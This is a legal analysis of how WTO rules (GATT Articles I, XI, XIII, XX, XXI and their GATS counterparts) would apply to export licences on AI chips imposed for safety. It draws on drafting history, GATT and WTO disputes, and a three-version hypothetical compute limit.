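# Can international trade law accommodate limits on AI computing power imposed for safety?

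## The trade rules that a limit on AI chips would meet

Most of the world's governments agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), dates from 1947, and its treaty on services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), took effect with the WTO in 1995. A government that joins promises not to ban or ration its exports and not to favour one foreign customer over another. Both treaties contain exceptions, chiefly for security and for protecting life and health.

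Those promises matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems need a great deal of computing power, or compute, and most of it comes from specialised chips that cross borders before they are used. A government that wants to slow or steer AI development can limit who may buy, export, rent or use large amounts of compute. If such a compute restriction stops chips from leaving the country, it is an export restriction, and the government needs an exception to justify it.

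### Why the chips are the place to apply a limit

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to take back. Chips are easier to control, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why. Compute is detectable, since a large training run takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver chips. It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, very few firms make these chips.

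Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far each layer of the industry is concentrated in a few firms, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Lithography for the most advanced chips scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100, with one firm doing close to nine tenths of the work. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scores 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, names the companies: ASML for the lithography machines, TSMC for packaging and nearly all advanced logic, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory.

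For trade law, this means only a handful of governments could impose a meaningful limit on AI chips at the source, and all other countries would be affected as customers.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Proposals of this kind therefore mostly target large clusters rather than individual chips. Such limits also become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Smuggled chips leave no records to trace, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Sastry and colleagues had already warned that some dangerous systems, such as narrow ones built for military use, need little compute. These problems don't make chip controls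 pointless today, but a lawyer defending one will have to explain why it still works.

### What an AI-safety justification is

Governments can require the same licence for different reasons. One may want to keep a rival's army from getting better weapons. Another may want its own firms to stay ahead, though it is unlikely to say so officially. An AI-safety justification rests on harm from AI itself, through accidents, loss of human control over a system, or misuse of a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A purely safety-based justification doesn't depend on the buyer's nationality, because a system that is dangerous because nobody can control it is also dangerous when a domestic firm trains it.

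Barnett's proposal is among the purest examples of a limit imposed for safety. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, and check on one another. The rules would apply to their own industries as well as foreign ones. He also wants to cover systems that are not yet dangerous themselves but could help someone build one that is, so the harm in those cases is some way off.

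*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies more on the risk of misuse. It proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keeping them away from "rogue actors", as existing export controls do with the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. That is still an AI-safety justification as this report uses the term, but it is much closer to what security officials have always done. The chip controls already in force are closer still. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes their main aim as limiting the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build high-end chips.

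In practice, governments will have several reasons for a limit at once. Barnett opens by citing risks to national security and to humanity in the same sentence, and a government whose limit was challenged would presumably argue every reason it had. It is still useful to separate the reasons, because the GATT's drafters sorted the exceptions by aim and circumstance, and a reason that fits one exception may be useless under another.

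### The four GATT articles

WTO members adopted the relevant articles unchanged from GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986). The older text uses "contracting party" for what is now called a "member".

Article I is the most-favoured-nation rule. If a member grants any advantage to a product bound for one country, it must grant the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product bound for every other member. The rule covers exports as well as imports, and "all rules and formalities" connected with them, including the paperwork for an export licence.

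Article XI, on quantitative restrictions, bars members from maintaining prohibitions or restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and other charges, "whether made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". Under narrow exceptions, a member may restrict exports temporarily to prevent or relieve a critical shortage of food or other essential products, or apply restrictions necessary for grading and marketing standards. The other exceptions concern farm and fishery imports. A government could tax chip exports without breaching Article XI (Article I would still apply to the tax), but the tax would not restrict what buyers do with the chips.

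Even if Article XI allows a member to restrict exports of a product to one country, Article XIII requires it to similarly restrict exports of the like product to all third countries.

Article XX of the GATT sets out general exceptions for measures with any of ten aims, lettered (a) to (j). The most relevant here is (b), for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It does not specify whether those lives must be inside the member's own territory. Paragraph (a) covers public morals, and (d) covers measures necessary to secure compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the GATT. A measure that fits one of the ten must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which trade lawyers call the chapeau, under which a member must not apply the measure so as to produce "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail",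 or as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

Article XXI, the security exception, has a different build:

- **(a)** A member need not hand over information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.
- **(b)** A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", followed by three headings:
  - **(i)** action relating to fissionable materials, or the materials they come from;
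  - **(ii)** action relating to traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war, and to traffic in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" (the military-supply clause);
  - **(iii)** action taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations" (the emergency clause).
- **(c)** A member may act on its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace and security.

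Article XXI differs from Article XX in two notable ways. It has no chapeau, so its text contains no test for discrimination or disguised protection. It also includes the words "which it considers" in (a) and (b), while Article XX uses "necessary" without them. It has long been unclear how far those three words reach. They might cover only the judgement that an action is necessary, or they might also cover the three headings, so that a member would decide for itself whether there is an emergency. Lawyers call a clause self-judging to the extent that the state relying on it decides whether its conditions hold. The question remained theoretical for decades because no panel interpreted Article XXI before April 2019 (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025).

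Comparing chips to uranium does not help much with the wording, because fissionable materials have their own heading and chips have to fit under one of the others.

### The counterparts for services

A developer who cannot buy a cluster can rent computing power through the cloud, which is trade in services. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995) recognises four ways of supplying a service, two of which matter for compute. A provider can supply the service from one member's territory into another's, as when a customer abroad logs in to a data centre, or through a commercial presence, as when a cloud company builds a data centre in the customer's country.

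Members owe one another less under the GATS than under the GATT. The most-favoured-nation rule (Article II) applies to services generally, apart from exemptions that a member has listed. The duties on market access (Article XVI) and on equal treatment with domestic suppliers (Article XVII) bind a member only in the sectors it has entered in its schedule of commitments. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, describes the duties that apply in all sectors as few. These three articles protect the services and service suppliers of other members, and the GATS has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT Article XI.

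GATS Article XIV corresponds to GATT Article XX, with the same paragraph on life and health and nearly the same chapeau. It has two additions that could matter for AI. Paragraph (a) also covers public order, but a footnote limits this to "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Paragraph (c), on securing compliance with other laws, explicitly includes laws relating to safety. GATS Article XIV *bis* is the security exception, with the same three headings as the GATT version in a different order. Unlike the GATT text, it requires members to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services "to the fullest extent possible" of the security measures they take and of when they end them.

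### How a dispute runs

Only governments can bring a WTO dispute, so a company that loses a sale has to persuade its own government to complain. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out what happens next.

The complaining member first asks for consultations. The other side should reply within 10 days and start talks, which are confidential, within 30. If the talks have not settled the matter after 60 days (20 in urgent cases), the complainant can ask for a panel, an ad hoc tribunal that normally has three people. None of them can be a citizen of either party unless both parties agree. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, where all WTO members sit. Only a consensus against the panel can stop it, and the complainant can prevent that consensus by objecting.

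The panel hears both sides and should report within six months, or nine at most. It may consult outside experts, and it can ask a group of specialists for a written opinion on a scientific or technical question. That power could matter a good deal if a case depended on whether an AI system is dangerous. The Dispute Settlement Body must then adopt the report within 60 days unless there is a consensus not to or a party appeals.

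Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. Three of its members hear each case, consider only questions of law, and have at most 90 days. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments to it. WTO members cannot adopt an appealed report until the appeal is over.

If a ruling against the exporting state does go through, the state has a "reasonable period", with 15 months as the guideline, to follow the panel's recommendation and bring its measure into line with the treaty. If it does nothing, the two sides can negotiate compensation, which is voluntary. If that fails, the complainant can ask for authorisation to retaliate by suspending concessions of its own, typically by raising tariffs on the other side's goods. The retaliation must match the damage, and an arbitrator settles disputes about the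 amount. It should begin in the same sector, but may extend to other sectors or even to another WTO treaty if that is the only practicable way. Nobody can force the losing state to withdraw the measure. WTO members have also promised not to declare a breach on their own authority or retaliate without permission.

Under GATT Article XXIII, a member can also complain that a measure has deprived it of a benefit it was due, even if the measure breaks no rule. If the complaint succeeds, the other member may keep the measure but should offer a "mutually satisfactory adjustment".

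The official time limits allow about 31 months between the first complaint and retaliation: two for consultations, twelve from the panel's creation to adoption after an appeal, fifteen to comply, and two for arbitration. Real cases take longer. The Cato Institute (2019), a Washington think tank, found that WTO disputes no longer kept to many of the official deadlines. Even in 31 months, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about seventeenfold at the slowest of the rates Barnett cites, so the chips in dispute might no longer be the ones a safety limit needs to cover.

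### A running example in three versions

This section tests one hypothetical measure against these rules. A state that produces advanced AI chips requires a licence to export large AI clusters, meaning enough chips to train a frontier model, and grants it only to buyers who accept safety conditions. The buyer must keep the chips at a declared site, report large training runs, stay below a fixed amount of compute in any one run, and let inspectors in to check. Each version of the measure has the same AI-safety justification, in the sense above, but affects different parties.

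| Version | Who must meet the safety conditions | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | Buyers in one named rival country | Buy without a licence |
| B | Every buyer, including those in the exporting state itself | Nobody is left out |
| C | Buyers in states that have joined an international agreement on AI | Face restrictions on sales, because their states are outside the agreement |

Version A takes the same form as the controls the United States has placed on advanced chips bound for China since October 2022, although the US government's reasons have been mainly about China as a rival and only partly about AI.

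Version B has partial models in domestic law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), though that rule covers models, not chip sales. Because version B covers domestic buyers, it is partly an internal regulation as well as an export control. If those buyers use imported chips, GATT Article III applies, which requires a member to treat imported products no less favourably than its own.

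Version C has only been proposed, though in several forms. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty text with notes, and worried especially about a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry and then leaves. Under the regime described in *How to Catch a GPU*, the parties would by default deny any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. A WTO member that stayed outside such an agreement would still be a WTO member, so exporting states would still have to honour all their GATT commitments to it.

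All three versions have the same safety conditions, which are equally hard to check in each. Ansari reports an estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop reliable metering built into the chips, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, the exporting state would have to rely on inspectors, data centre records and the buyer's own reports.

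## 1947 to 2018: how the security exception was written and why it was rarely tested

Governments first wrote the security exception for the charter of a proposed International Trade Organization (ITO), which they negotiated between 1946 and 1948. The GATT was a side agreement on tariffs, and its drafters copied the exception from a late draft of the charter. The US Congress then refused to ratify the charter, so the ITO never came into being. Governments have not amended the GATT's exception since.

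### Drafting the clause

American officials wrote most of the text but disagreed about how broad the exception should be. The State Department wanted it narrow. The military departments thought the draft of May 1946 "much too narrow" because they wanted a free hand over the raw materials that American defence needed. State officials answered that a broad clause would give every other country "carte blanche" to break its promises. This account comes from *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* by Kho, McNamara and colleagues (2024), which relies heavily on archival work by the legal scholar Pinchis-Paulsen. Kho and colleagues are mostly trade lawyers arguing against the US government's present view, though they set out its replies.

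The wording changed a good deal in two years:

| Draft | What it provided |
|---|---|
| US proposal, September 1946 | Security items sit in one list with health, morals and the rest. Nothing about what a member "considers". |
| New York, early 1947 | The whole list, security included, falls under a ban on arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. |
| US drafts, May to July 1947 | Security gets its own article, without that ban. By July it covers action that a member "may consider to be necessary". |
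| Geneva, September 1947 | "Which it considers necessary", followed by the numbered headings. "Directly or indirectly" enters the military-supply clause. The GATT took over this version. |
| Havana, March 1948 | Adds that a member may act "either singly or with other States", and that the military establishment may be that "of any country". |

The drafters deliberately left a discrimination test out of Article XXI. The British had asked for one because they feared abuse, but the Americans removed it because they thought it might block legitimate uses. Its absence helps a state whose compute restriction names one rival, as in version A of the running example. The Havana additions came too late to be included in the GATT. They would have suited version C, where states limit compute together under an agreement, but the GATT's phrase "any action" is probably broad enough to cover joint action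 anyway.

The best-known exchange about the clause took place in Geneva on 24 July 1947 and is recorded in the UN Economic and Social Council's *Verbatim Report. Thirty-Third Meeting of Commission A* (1947). The Dutch delegate, Speekenbrink, said he had read the clause many times and still could not understand it. He asked what an "emergency in international relations" was, and whether his country, with no peace treaties yet signed, could protect its farmers because it needed food. He feared "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". John Leddy replied for the United States that the drafters had to strike a balance. They could not make the clause so tight that it prohibited real security measures, or so broad that governments would use it for "measures which really have a commercial purpose". He said the term "emergency" referred chiefly to situations like the two years before the United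 States entered the Second World War, when it already controlled its trade rigidly because of the fighting in Europe. The chairman added that the atmosphere inside the ITO would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse.

Lawyers often quote Leddy's answer to explain the present text, but the version that he and Speekenbrink were discussing didn't yet contain the word "considers", as the blog post *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018) points out. The meeting turned to the new American draft afterwards, and the Australian delegate worried that "any action which it may consider to be necessary" was very wide. Leddy reassured him that nobody could claim that a member acting under the article was violating the charter, but a member harmed by the action could still seek redress. Australia withdrew its reservation. The redress Leddy described survives in GATT Article XXIII, which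 lets a member complain about a lost benefit even where no rule is broken.

The US government now treats this as proof that the drafters meant the clause to be wholly self-judging. It is decent evidence, but Leddy was talking about action that fits the article and didn't say who decides whether it fits.

The drafting history is mixed on who decides whether a security measure is justified. In London in 1946, nobody challenged an absolute right of appeal to the International Court of Justice in security matters. In July 1947, the US military departments proposed giving each member "independent power of interpretation" over such measures, but most of the US delegation rejected the proposal. The US government has since said that they rejected it because the text already gave members that power. Edmund Kellogg, the State Department lawyer who first added the phrase "which it may deem necessary",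 explained that he meant to let each member decide whether a measure was necessary. According to Kho and colleagues, that was the only question he meant to leave to members.

US senators strongly objected to any foreign body judging US security matters. *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018) reproduces a US summary from September 1947, which states that members could apply the exceptions "as they themselves determine", followed by "Senate Finance Committee" in brackets. This looks like a promise to senators, and other governments had no part in it.

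The fairest reading is probably that each member was to judge what its security required, while most delegates expected someone to check whether a measure came under one of the headings. *The First Generation of National Security Exceptions*, a later legal study, also concludes that the drafters never intended unlimited discretion, and WTO panels since 2019 have reached a similar conclusion from the same history. In 1949 neither the ITO nor the International Court could do this checking, because Congress had not yet acted on the charter that was to create the ITO and provide for review by the Court. Until then the GATT had only meetings of its member governments, which could vote.

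### Czechoslovakia against the United States

Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, a founding member of the GATT, in February 1948. That year the United States grouped countries for export licensing. Exports to some countries needed no licence, while those to Eastern Europe faced close scrutiny. Czechoslovakia protested to Washington in December and took the matter to the GATT's members in May 1949.

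The WTO's *Article XXI*, a summary of the case file, lists four claims against the United States. The first was that sorting customers by country broke the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I. The second was that the United States administered the licences in a way that broke Article XIII, which requires restrictions to be applied evenly. The third was that it held back scarce goods to suit its own interest, when Article XX required fair international distribution. The fourth was that the controls went beyond what the military-supply clause allowed.

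For the last claim, the Czechoslovaks quoted a US representative who had told the UN General Assembly that the aim was to stop shipments "that would contribute significantly to the military potential of that region". This standard is much looser than the treaty's. The clause covers goods traded to supply a military establishment, whereas nearly everything a modern industry uses adds something to a country's military potential. At the hearing in Annecy on 8 June 1949, the Czechoslovak delegate Augenthaler complained that Washington had stretched "war material" until no one knew what it covered. He added that a government could use the same reasoning to shut out imports, by saying that dependence on foreign supplies endangered its security. GATT's *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949) reports the arguments on both sides.

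The United States replied that its controls were highly selective, covering about 200 of 3,000 groups of goods, and that it had no wish to refuse licences for peaceful use. An exporter who thought a refusal mistaken could go to an appeal board. Augenthaler answered that only American exporters could use the board, and that they often preferred not to annoy the officials. On Article I, the US delegate Evans argued that a country imposing restrictions for security didn't have to put every destination through the same formalities.

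The other governments sided with Washington for different reasons:

- Cuba found no facts behind the charge and added that Article XXI overrode Article I.
- Pakistan agreed that Article XXI stood by itself, but thought the evidence thin and wanted the two governments to talk.
- Britain held that every country must have the last resort on questions of its own security, while warning the members not to undermine the agreement.

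Augenthaler had asked whether licensing rules that differed by country conformed to Article I. The chairman, Wilgress of Canada, ruled that this was the wrong question, since the United States was relying on exceptions to that article. He instead asked members to vote on whether the United States had failed to carry out its obligations through its administration of export licences. Only Czechoslovakia voted yes. Seventeen members, including the United States, voted no, while India, Lebanon and Syria abstained and two members were absent. The one-sentence decision gives no reasons. Augenthaler said that his government did not regard it as legally valid and would feel free to protect its own interests.

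### What the vote is worth

A state defending a limit on chip exports would certainly cite the 1949 ruling, the only one GATT members made on export licensing for security. The agreement that set up the WTO requires the organisation to be guided by GATT decisions.

It is hard to say, though, what the members decided. A government could vote no because it thought that the facts were missing, that Article XXI displaced Article I, or that each country should be the sole judge of its own security. Only the second of these is a general point of law, and the opening words of Article XXI ("Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed") already establish it. Because Wilgress changed the question, the members also never ruled on whether the licensing would have broken the most-favoured-nation rule without the exception. Nor did they define "supplying a military establishment", and Ikeda (2023) was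 still proposing criteria for that phrase more than seventy years later.

The voters included the defendant and several of its allies, a year into the Marshall Plan, so they were hardly a court. In *Confidential Report by the Chairman of the United States Delegation*, Willoughby (1949), who headed the delegation, explained that it was consistent American policy to avoid any impression that the GATT's members formed an international organisation. According to the WTO's summary, nobody submitted the vote for adoption. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) finds the reasoning in the few export-control cases incoherent, but he still takes the early history as a sign of how powerful the exception was. That seems right as a description of how governments behaved, but the vote is weak legal authority. It gives some support to selective licensing of goods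 with military uses, and almost none to a limit on compute justified by the danger of the AI system itself.

### From Portugal to Nicaragua

Later, governments mostly used the exception to justify boycotts and embargoes. When Portugal joined the GATT in 1961, Ghana was boycotting Portuguese goods because of Portugal's war in Angola. Ghana argued that each member was the sole judge of its security needs, and that a danger could be potential as well as actual. The second argument is close to the one a government worried about future AI systems would want to make, but nobody ruled on it.

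Sweden made a bolder security argument in 1975, when it set a quota on imported shoes on the grounds that a country without a shoe industry could not equip itself in a crisis. This was roughly what Speekenbrink had worried about, although his concern was food. Other members doubted Sweden's reasoning, and it ended the quota on leather and plastic shoes two years later.

During the Falklands war of 1982, the European Community, Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina, although only Britain was fighting. SUNS (1988), a trade news service, also lists New Zealand. Argentina protested, and that November GATT's members adopted the *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982). Under the decision, governments should inform other members "to the fullest extent possible" of trade measures they take under Article XXI, the security exception, but may withhold sensitive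 information. Members affected by such a measure keep all their rights under the agreement. The decision leaves open who judges whether the exception applies. Its practical effect on a compute restriction would be modest, because the exporting state should announce the limit but need not ask permission.

In 1985 the United States imposed a total trade embargo on Nicaragua. It accepted a panel only on condition that the panel not examine whether its use of Article XXI was valid. The panel therefore found that it could not say whether the United States was in breach. It also asked how members could prevent excessive use of the exception if each user alone interpreted it. The members never adopted the report. Nicaragua and Argentina then sought tighter rules, unsuccessfully, in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. As Kho and colleagues report, the US government counts this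 failure as further proof that everybody accepted a self-judging clause. But the failure could equally mean that members couldn't agree on a replacement.

### The export-control groups

Meanwhile, the controls that Czechoslovakia had attacked grew into a permanent system. In late 1949, a few months after the vote, the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as COCOM. It worked informally in Paris, without a treaty. Its members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods, including computers, that they would keep from the communist countries. Any member could veto an exception. Japan joined in 1952.

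COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and had 42 participating states by the end of 2017, including Russia. The participants maintain common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which cover some chips and computers. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and the arrangement does not designate any country as an adversary.

Both groups restricted exports that Article XI protects, and COCOM discriminated by design. Yet in a review of nearly eighty years, Jaffe identifies only two complaints of this kind before China's in 2022: the Czechoslovak one and South Korea's against Japan in 2019.

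One explanation is that governments accept such controls as lawful. Practice can inform how a treaty is interpreted if it shows that the parties agree on the treaty's meaning. Most large trading states license dual-use exports themselves, so a ruling against the practice would also threaten the complainant's own controls. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to control exports of goods related to weapons of mass destruction. In its complaint, China contrasts the 2,800 items on the US control list with about 1,800 under international regimes. This offers some support for the explanation, because China seems to treat the shorter list as normal.

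The other explanation is that suing was pointless or dangerous. The Soviet Union never belonged to the GATT, and China had no seat in it during the COCOM years, so the main targets could not complain. Poland, Romania and Hungary joined between 1967 and 1973 and could complain, but until 1995 a defendant could block a panel or its report. Jaffe thinks governments have deliberately left the question vague because they don't want to examine one another's rights where national security is involved.

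The U.S. State Department telegram *The United States (GATT) Delegation to the Secretary of State* (1951) reports that Czechoslovakia was reserving the right to bring two more complaints about refused licences, so its later silence was not a sign of agreement. The two countries ended their GATT obligations to each other that same year.

Reluctance to bring cases explains the lack of challenges in the COCOM period better than acceptance of the controls does. Acceptance is a more plausible explanation after 1995, when defendants could no longer veto panels and more of the targeted states had joined the WTO. The evidence for it is strongest for weapons-related goods on lists that many states have agreed. A state that limits compute to prevent loss of control over AI could rely on that practice only to the extent that its list resembled those lists, and it would have trouble relying on it at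 all for chips going to a civilian buyer with no military connection.

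## 1988 to 2014: when an export licence breaks the rules

When GATT's members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint in 1949, they did not decide whether American export licensing would have broken the rules without a security exception, and no panel has decided that question since. But panels have ruled on licences that governments used for commercial reasons, first in a case about chips, and those rulings are a fairly good guide to how a licence for AI chips would fare.

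### Japan's chip licences

In the mid-1980s, American chipmakers accused Japanese rivals of dumping, meaning selling abroad at unfairly low prices. In September 1986 the two governments agreed that Japan would monitor its firms' costs and export prices, including prices on sales to third countries. The European Economic Community complained that this raised prices for European buyers. A GATT panel's report on the dispute, *Japan* (1988), describes how the monitoring worked.

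Japan already licensed chip exports to enforce the COCOM lists. From November 1986 its trade ministry, MITI, also used these licences to check prices. Two months later it lowered the value at which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000, and the number of applications almost doubled. Japan said it had never refused a licence because of price. MITI only asked firms not to sell below cost. These requests had no legal force, but an exporter who failed to report its prices risked a fine or six months in prison.

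The panel found that Japan had breached Article XI in two ways, one of which was its pressure on firms. Because Article XI refers to "measures" and not to laws or regulations, the panel held that even a non-binding request can count if it gives firms enough reason to comply and the restriction depends essentially on government action. Japan met both conditions, partly because it had told Washington that it was using "administrative guidance" to cut production. A government that asked its few chipmakers for a voluntary promise not to export large AI clusters would therefore risk breaching Article XI.

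Japan's other breach was taking up to three months to issue export licences. An earlier panel had treated an import licence as automatic, and so harmless, when the government issued it on the fifth working day after the application. The 1988 panel saw no reason to treat export licences differently, so it held that Japan's delays were restrictions in themselves.

Japan also argued that its aim of preventing dumping was a good one, since the GATT itself condemns dumping. The panel replied that the article on dumping lets importing countries impose duties but doesn't mention exporting countries, so it could not justify an export restriction. By the same reasoning, AI safety would not justify an export restriction unless one of the exceptions covered it.

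Japan changed its system after the ruling. Raghavan (1989), in *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*, reports that Japan's ambassador promised to collect price information only after the chips had left. Monitoring of this kind would be little use for a compute limit, because the government would learn about a dangerous cluster only once it was abroad.

### Licences that leave officials a choice

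The 1999 Indian case concerned licences for imports of farm, textile and industrial goods. As Jaffe recounts, the panel cited the Japanese ruling and held that any discretionary or non-automatic licence is a restriction, because "certain imports may not be permitted". Article XI covers imports and exports in the same sentence, so the same reasoning applies to export licences.

On this view, the power to refuse a licence breaks the rules, however rarely officials use it. According to the WTO's *United States of America Member profile*, US officials reviewed nearly 33,000 applications for export licences in 2019 and denied about 1.1 percent. That low rate would not be much of a defence. It also understates the effect on exports, since exporters who know which sales the government will refuse may not apply.

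The next ruling, *China – Raw Materials* (2012), dealt with Chinese limits on mineral exports, some of which China defended on health and conservation grounds. The panel separately held that the licensing system added a restriction of its own, because officials had undefined discretion to ask applicants for an unspecified number of "other" documents. But it accepted that a licence can be lawful if it merely carries out a measure that another provision justifies, and it named Articles XX and XXI among the possible justifications.

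The Appellate Body later declared the panel's findings on licensing to be of no legal effect because the complainants had not set out those claims clearly enough. It did not reject the panel's reasoning, which still makes sense. If an exception allows a government to ban an export, it should also allow the paperwork needed to enforce the ban.

Under these cases, a licence that the government issues within days to everyone who applies is not a restriction. If approval is not automatic, the licence is a restriction and breaches Article XI unless it only carries out a measure that another WTO provision justifies.

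A compute restriction would be safer in a trade dispute if it used a fixed compute threshold and a closed list of documents, even though the threshold would need regular revision. AI regulators may want looser criteria because the technology changes quickly, but a rule letting them demand "any other information relevant to safety" would look a lot like the Chinese rule.

### Telling the WTO

A 2012 WTO decision also requires members to notify the WTO every two years of all quantitative restrictions in force, with a legal justification for each. The WTO's *How to notify Quantitative Restrictions (QR)* lists ten kinds of measure that count as quantitative restrictions, including outright prohibitions, prohibitions "except under defined conditions", non-automatic licences and "voluntary" export restraints. Export taxes and automatic import licences do not count.

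WTO members notify some security controls. The WTO Secretariat reports that several have listed export restrictions on weapons and nuclear materials. WTO's *European Union #9102 (v.1)* (2022) records the EU's notification of its bans on exports to Russia, which the EU classed as prohibitions and conditional prohibitions and justified under Article XXI.

There is less on record about AI chips. According to the blog post *How could China respond to recent US export controls?* (2022), the United States filed a list on 3 October 2022, days before it announced its controls on chips for China, and the list did not include those controls. The United States filed again in October 2024. In 2026, Jaffe knew of no US notification that covered the chip controls. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Chinese representatives had demanded that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands notify the WTO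 of their agreement to restrict chip technology and of the measures that followed.

A government that notifies a restriction has to say publicly which exception it relies on, possibly years before any dispute, but notification does not make the restriction lawful. The government would have to explain the inconsistency if it cited Article XXI for a limit it had presented at home as protection against AI accidents, or Article XX(b) for a limit aimed at one rival. Citing membership of an AI treaty would not be enough, because the WTO's guidance, as Jaffe quotes it, calls for a WTO justification even where a restriction stems from another international agreement.

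### Is the breach an open question?

Despite these rulings, Jaffe argues that it is "very much an open question" whether export controls imposed for national security breach Articles I and XI. If they do not, the exporting state could win without relying on an exception.

No panel has decided the point. In the Japanese case, the Europeans challenged only the delays that the price checks had caused, not the COCOM controls. South Korea challenged Japanese export licences under both articles in 2019 but withdrew the case before a ruling.

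Jaffe's argument from the text is less convincing. Article XI was meant to replace other trade barriers with tariffs, so he suggests that "export licences" might mean only the licences a government uses to share out a quota. But the article lists quotas and licences separately and then adds "or other measures". He also reads the Japanese case as one about licences that worked like a quota on chips bound for the United States. According to the GATT panel's report, however, the disputed monitoring covered sales to other countries and concerned prices, and the panel held that delay alone was enough for a breach.

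Jaffe draws another argument from *China – Rare Earths* (2014), in which the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. Their claim against China's export quotas was under Article XI. China also required firms exporting some of these minerals to have a record of exporting and a minimum amount of capital. The complainants challenged those conditions under separate promises China had made when it joined the WTO. The panel found that the conditions broke those promises and made no finding on them under Article XI. Jaffe infers that the complainants did not think Article XI covered limits other than quotas. Their choice of claims is weak evidence for that, especially since the United States and the European Union had challenged China's licensing under Article XI in the raw materials case.

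The raw materials ruling supports a better argument. If a licence that carries out a justified measure is consistent with Article XI, a panel that expects the security defence to succeed does not have to find a breach first. Jaffe is probably right about this, but it only changes the order of the reasoning, because the exporting state still has to show that the exception applies.

His own article contains some of the evidence against his position, including the WTO guidance that treats security restrictions as exceptions needing a justification. WTO staff took the same view in ACSS's *A Conversation with World Trade Organization* (2025), the record of a discussion with an association of sanctions specialists. They described export controls as a subset of quantitative restrictions, which members may use as exceptions and have to notify. The staff cannot issue binding interpretations, so their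 view and the EU's notification show only how people who work with the rules understand them.

The treaty's structure seems more important. Article XXI expressly permits action relating to traffic in arms and in goods that supply a military establishment. Governments would hardly need that permission for their exports if a licence imposed for security never breached Article XI.

Jaffe's doubt supports an AI-safety limit even less than it supports an ordinary security control, because much of it rests on the practice of COCOM and its successors, which hardly covers chips for civilian buyers. A government planning such a limit should assume that the limit breaches Article XI and needs an exception.

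### What versions A and B would breach

In version A of the running example, only buyers in one named rival country need a licence. In version B every buyer needs one, at home and abroad. If the rival is a WTO member, the results are as follows:

| GATT article | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| I: same advantages for all members | Breach | Probably no breach |
| XI: no export restrictions | Breach | Breach |
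| XIII: restrictions must apply evenly | Breach | Probably no breach |

Version A breaches Article I because the exporting state gives buyers elsewhere an advantage, namely chips without a licence, that it withholds from buyers in the rival country. The article's duty of equal treatment extends to export formalities such as licences. (Jaffe writes in places that Article I outlaws most-favoured-nation treatment, when in fact it requires it.)

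He thinks a claim under Article I would be weak, partly because nobody made one in *China – Rare Earths*. But China's quotas limited exports to the world as a whole, so the complainants could not show that China favoured any customer. Version A favours every customer except the rival, which is also why it breaches Article XIII.

Version B removes most of this problem. Its conditions apply to buyers rather than countries, and a buyer anywhere can accept them. Some discrimination might remain in practice. If a country's law bars foreign inspectors from its data centres, no buyer there can qualify, and its government could argue that the treatment is equal only in form.

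Equal treatment does not make the licence comply with Article XI, however. The exporting state might argue that the licence is automatic because anyone who accepts the conditions gets one. But a buyer who wants to train a model above the compute limit cannot accept them, and the WTO's list of ten kinds of restriction includes a prohibition except under defined conditions. Checking a site and arranging inspections would also take far longer than five working days.

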